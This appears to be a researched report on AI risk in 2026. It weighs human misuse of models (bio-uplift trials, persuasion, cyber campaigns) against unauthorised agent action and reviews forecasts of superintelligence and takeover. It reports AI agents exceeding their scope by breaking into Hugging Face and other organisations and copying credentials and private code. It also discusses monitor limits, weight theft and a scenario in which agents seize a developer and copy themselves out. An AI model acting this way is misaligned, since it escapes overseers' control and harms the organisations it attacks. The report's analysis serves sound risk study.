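Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in biology with 153 novices. They randomly assigned people to do a series of laboratory tasks either with language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Together, the tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

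So few people finished that a difference of one person doesn't show whether the models helped, hindered or had no effect. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit, such as one that turned most novices into competent virologists, but it can't exclude a moderate one.

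The models have also changed. Anthropic writes that its 2025 tests clearly showed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about today's models. A lack of manual skill was probably part of what stopped the novices. A better model can't supply that skill directly, although it might be better at working out why an experiment had failed. Only repeating the trial with current models would settle how much the change in models matters.

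The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were instead working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had confined this work to two of its weakest models, which the company thinks gave mainly clerical help. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

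A trial with novices can't show how much a model helps experts. Helping novices would increase the number of people who could make a weapon, while helping experts would speed up people who might succeed anyway. In Anthropic's cases, scientists hid who they were to get access to American models, but Anthropic doesn't take this as a sign that a biological attack is imminent. It examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

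The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI changed people's minds more effectively than the champions and was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Yet almost nobody noticed the influence campaigns, probably because they had trouble reaching people, whereas the dating apps had already got 25,000 people into conversation. If reach was the problem, better models should help fraudsters sooner than propagandists, at least until propagandists can hold long conversations with large numbers of people.

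### What "Critical" and other ratings claim

Developers also rate how much their models could help an attacker. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. GPT-6 Astra became its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI may have used different wording for the 2026 rating.

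A Critical rating describes what the model can do, not whether anyone has used it that way or whether an ordinary customer could. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of Astra could do defensive work at launch, such as reviewing code for security, while OpenAI blocked the creation of attack code and planned to give trusted users wider access later. The rating also doesn't mean that the model nearly always succeeds, since Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the attack on Hugging Face.

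The rating is evidence about more than misuse. A model that can break into well-protected systems without help can do so for a criminal or when nobody has asked it to. People can therefore cite the same rating to argue that either hazard is the larger one.

Anthropic has a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but that without safeguards it could give substantial help to attackers with ample resources. A model below CB-2 can therefore still be dangerous. Strong safeguards, in turn, don't prove that a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic describes the biology restrictions on Fable 5 as a precaution it took because the evidence had become uncertain.

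All these ratings are the companies' own judgments. They are useful for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but they don't measure how many people want to cause harm or how likely those people are to succeed, and the size of the hazard depends on both.

### Misuse compared with unauthorised action

An agent's action is unauthorised if it falls outside the scope the agent was given and no human asked for it. The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example. The table compares the two hazards.

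| | Misuse | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Anthropic banned 832 accounts in a year for cyber misuse alone | Fewer known incidents, though OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late October 2026 |
| Worst harm so far | Theft of over a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records | The break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents copied credentials and private code |
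| Worst plausible harm | A deliberately released pandemic virus, or attacks on essential services | Copies of a capable agent that spread and improve beyond the developer's control |
| Reversibility | Banned users return under new names, and nobody can recall stolen data or a released virus | The developer can stop its own runs within hours but can't recall copied weights |

Human misuse has clearly done more harm so far than agents' unauthorised break-ins. Victims of misuse include ordinary people who lost money or had their identity records stolen, whereas most of the break-ins that companies disclosed did limited damage. The frequencies are harder to compare, because a banned account may have harmed nobody, one agent may have probed many organisations, and both counts depend on who was looking for incidents.

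Still, the 2026 incidents are strong evidence against the view that serious harm requires intent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude broke into three real organisations, though nobody at either company wanted them to.

Unauthorised action could also grow faster than misuse, because it doesn't require malicious users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a criminal, and one in 10,000 agent runs for everyone else causes harm comparable to a criminal's run. If all users run agents equally often and every criminal run succeeds, the two groups do about the same damage. Most of the reported incidents happened in tests where agents were told to attack something, often with safeguards off, so the rate for ordinary customers is probably much lower than one in 10,000. But that rate applies to nearly all users, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

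Another objection, from the people who worry most about takeoff, is that a runaway might be so much worse than ordinary crime that even a small chance of one outweighs everything in the threat reports. Suppose misuse costs $50 billion a year and a runaway would cost $500 trillion. Their expected costs are equal if the yearly chance of a runaway is one in 10,000. A few years of incident reports could not establish whether the true chance is above or below that, because a hazard that unlikely would usually leave no trace in them.

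The arithmetic is right, but it applies to misuse too. A person who used a model to start a pandemic could also cause far more harm than anything on record, so the fair comparison is between the worst cases of runaway and misuse. Present evidence doesn't settle which risk is greater, because the chance of a runaway depends partly on inconclusive growth models, and the chance of a catastrophic biological attack depends on how many capable people would want to carry one out, which is also very uncertain.

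One can also accept the objection and still agree with Altman, because his claim was about the main danger in the near term. A hazard that is smaller now may deserve more prevention if it could become irreversible. Someone could also combine the two dangers by telling an agent to copy itself to other machines, and the agent would then need no goal of its own. None of the developers' misuse reports describes such an attempt.

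### Safeguards against one hazard or both

Some safeguards work against both human misuse and harmful actions an agent takes on its own. Protecting a model's weights stops both a thief and an escaping agent, and fixing a flaw in PHP prevents either from exploiting it. Classifiers that block attack code can stop an agent from writing it, whether or not a customer asked for it.

Classifiers work less well where harmful and useful requests look the same. Two of Anthropic's biology cases involved research on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or weapons, and its classifier did not block most of the work. Anthropic had designed the classifier mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. It concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biology abilities only to users it has vetted.

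Monitoring also helps against both hazards, provided it covers customers as well as the developer's own agents. OpenAI now checks all tool use by Astra's outside customers for signs that the model is misbehaving, which takes significant computing power, but it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. To catch misuse, a monitor has to detect a harmful purpose even when the model is doing exactly what the customer asked. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so there may be no single developer that sees enough to recognise the plan.

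Identity checks, regional blocks and account bans mainly guard against misuse, and they don't screen out an honest customer's agent. They also work poorly against determined users. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Its operator returned within days and had the software use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A strict developer can make misuse less convenient, but the harm it prevents depends on what users can get elsewhere, including from open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

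Human approval can stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, but it doesn't prevent misuse when the attacker is the one approving. GTG-1002's operators approved every major step of their campaign, so approval only kept Claude working towards their aims. Training a model to stay strictly within its user's instructions has the same limitation. Unless the model also refuses harmful work, this training makes it more dependable for criminals as well as safer with honest users.

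Shutting a model down works against a runaway that depends on the developer's computers, but it is a crude response to misuse because stopping one criminal this way would also cut off every other customer, including people who defend networks. Calif found the PHP flaws with a model rated High for cybersecurity. If the developer had withdrawn that model because of its value to attackers, it would have stopped the audit too.

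## What forecasters and researchers expect

Forecasters can draw on growth models, benchmark trends and company data that nobody has managed to combine in one equation, but their forecasts can't be checked until the predicted dates arrive. By late 2026, published dates for when AI would outperform people at nearly everything ranged from 2027 to 2047, partly because forecasters were predicting different events under different conditions.

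### Forecasts made after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revised its forecast dates on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

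One of their methods assumes no further acceleration. It draws a straight line from the recent improvement in "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, and reaches the milestone in July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty. So the milestone could come early even if the loop isn't self-sustaining. Another method extends staff's self-reported speed-ups and gives mid-2028, though such reports may be too optimistic.

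Their full simulation gives an even earlier median, February 2027, but it deserves less trust. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026, the speed-up they inferred from METR's result. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. When a model gives an observation such a low probability, the model is probably wrong somewhere, and the few simulated futures that match the observation share its errors. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

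Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test of takeoff speed, said in an interview on 16 November that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers didn't slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself.

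*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the text of three lectures in which Christiano calls the risk of an AI takeover high within three years and meaningful within six to 12 months. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and nobody can stop them. If developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would expect the odds of a takeover to be "something like a coin flip". He also says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply these numbers, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

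In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano, whose main short-term worry is that AI companies are automating their own research, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of the work that goes into it. Christiano changed his mind about the speed because of how well AI recently did on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of recent reports from METR and Anthropic.

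The step from superintelligence to takeover is more open to dispute. Christiano argues that humanity might struggle to recover from something like the Hugging Face attack if a far more capable model carried it out. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but lists several ways it could end better, such as the agents stopping once they had their reward, or people noticing while they could still reverse the damage. He also expects slightly later dates, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

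### Slower forecasts

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of people who publish AI research, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that the same survey put full automation of labour at 2116. They explain that this second milestone requires economic deployment as well as ability, but 69 years is a long time for employers not to adopt machines that do every task better. They also report that framing the same question differently can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 forecast was 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 survey. This is decent evidence that researchers' expectations have moved earlier, but the survey is too sensitive to framing to be good evidence about any particular decade.

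The survey also predates METR's assessment, so its results may differ from the November forecasts partly because respondents had older information. And its question covers a broader event, machines that outperform humans at every task. A single task that AI can't master would delay that event, but it would delay a superhuman AI researcher only if AI research required that task.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in late November, had seen the newer evidence and was still much more cautious. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly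 human speed. The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, since a 20% chance would already justify a serious plan.

Ramez Naam argues that the fast forecasts rely on benchmarks that favour tidy tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, and that forecasters then extend those results to messy work. At OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts implied. The problem had looked smaller to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had estimated that the tasks models can manage are two or three times shorter in companies' internal work than on METR's benchmark, and that this gap did not seem to be growing rapidly.

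Whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing matters more than its size. If task lengths double every four months, a constant threefold gap puts real work only about six months behind the benchmark. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, the lag grows each year and benchmark trends become a poor guide to when AI can automate research.

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast is between these views. *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, from the geopolitics podcast The Long Game, quotes his forecast of AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030. Some of his readers replied that this did not match their experience of using AI at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

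### From automated research to superintelligence

Most of these forecasts give a date for some level of ability, which is different from takeoff speed. One forecaster could expect automated AI research in 2040 and superintelligence three months later, while another could expect automated AI research in 2027 and superintelligence in 2037. Only a few forecasters have published estimates of the time between these milestones.

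In the AI Futures Project's original scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The group's December 2025 model was slower, and the Japanese technology journalist Isshiki gives its representative dates in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). StationLM's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) gives Greenblatt's view, but it is a third-party summary of an August interview, so its figures are less reliable than a published forecast. Lifland and colleagues also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson.

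| Forecast | Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | Full automation of coding, 2027 | Superintelligence, 2027 | Up to a year |
| The same scenario at 65% of its pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | About a year and a half |
| AI Futures model, December 2025 (Isshiki) | Automated coder, May 2031 | Superintelligence, July 2034 | About three years |
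| Greenblatt, August 2026 (StationLM) | Full automation of AI research, 2030–31 | Superintelligence, 2032–33 | About two years |
| Davidson's toy model, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | Superintelligence, about a year after November 2026 | Less than a year |

These estimates have different starting points. A company can automate coding before the rest of its research, so the first three include a stage that the last two leave out. Davidson's estimate also assumes that better software alone is enough for an intelligence explosion, a question that growth models leave open.

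Subtracting a forecaster's median date for automation from their median date for superintelligence can give a misleading estimate of the time between the two. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely: automation in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029, automation in 2030 and superintelligence in 2035, or automation in 2040 and superintelligence in 2041. The median dates are 2030 and 2035, five years apart, but the median wait is one year.

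Greenblatt expects the first year after full automation to bring four to five years' worth of ordinary AI progress, and Christiano thinks ten years' worth in one year is possible. By comparison, METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about two years' worth.

Christiano's scenario would probably fail his own test for a slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a related test, in which world output doubles over eight years before it first doubles in two. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled in 2028, the slower doubling in either test would not have happened first. But building factories and power stations takes time, so output could still rise gradually even if AI ability did not.

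### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed public record of forecasts, and it has erred in both directions. The group says that 2027 was its most likely single year when it published *AI 2027*, and that its medians were somewhat later. By December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. METR's report later suggested that the group had underestimated this speedup.

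In January, Kokotajlo predicted "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. In November, the group settled on 2027 for a harder milestone than automated coding. It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but a date that moves back by years and then forward again within 12 months should have wide error bars.

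When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. Results varied widely between measures. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of the predicted value, while leading developers' revenue was at 80% and later overtook the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution rose very sharply during 2026 or at least one of these measurements is badly off. Both could be true, because speed-ups are hard to measure.

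Other forecasters mostly underestimated the pace of progress in 2026. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt had also predicted that models could handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's benchmark suggested when the results were easy and cheap to check. He later raised that factor to about 20. In Patel's *Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Christiano gave advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He says his clearest mistake was expecting slower progress.

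These errors concern intermediate steps, such as benchmark scores and speed-ups. No forecast of takeoff itself has resolved yet, and Sarma and colleagues point out that without resolved forecasts nobody can tell whose probabilities are reliable. Someone who predicted 2026 well might still be wrong about what follows full automation, because there is no earlier case to learn from.

### Shared evidence and interests

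The November forecasts are less independent than their number suggests. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest single source, and Christiano cites it too. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström then wrote that Christiano's interview had added to his reasons for expecting faster progress. Forecasters also share models. One METR researcher had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If METR overestimated AI's role at Anthropic, many of these dates would have to move later together.

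The group's policy aims could also bias its forecasts. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that it advocates a temporary pause in frontier research, and forecasting an early date would make a pause seem more urgent. But the group also published later dates when progress seemed slow, which weakened its case for a pause. Christiano wants developers to pause too, though a pause would go against the commercial interest of the company whose foundation he helps govern.

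AI companies have an incentive to forecast powerful AI because such forecasts can help them raise money. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt explained why he thought this unlikely. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted it to be more precise.

The AI Impacts survey has a different weakness, which is that people who publish AI papers may have no practice at forecasting. Naam's evidence also has a selection problem, because it comes from companies that chose to release data and provides little information about Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

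### What the forecasts imply for a limited deployment

Almost all of these predictions concern what a frontier company can do with its own weights, data and computers. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would speed up the development of successors without giving customers' agents any new access to their own weights. Limits on customers would do little to prevent Christiano's takeover scenario, which in Häggström's summary starts with a swarm of agents inside a developer that take control of the company and copy themselves out.

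A limited deployment could still make theft easier. Christiano thinks that AI companies' security is too weak to keep a very powerful model from leaking while they delay its release. Mowshowitz thinks a model kept inside the company has at least some chance of being protected against a state, but that this seems impossible for a model that runs on several companies' clouds, across a large share of the world's GPUs. On this argument, the more widely a developer sells access, the less sure it can be that nobody else has a copy.

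Faster progress would also make each limit go out of date sooner. If models improve at twice the old rate, a developer that reviews its limits once a year will find the assumptions behind them as outdated as they would have been after two years at the old rate.

In the earlier comparison of costs, a runaway with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 was as large an expected danger as misuse. Christiano's figure of 10% is a thousand times higher, so on the same assumptions a runaway would be the larger expected danger even if he overestimated its probability a hundredfold. It would also be a near-term danger, contrary to Altman's view in 2023. But these conclusions rest on one person's subjective estimate, and the danger he describes comes mainly from AI companies' internal research.
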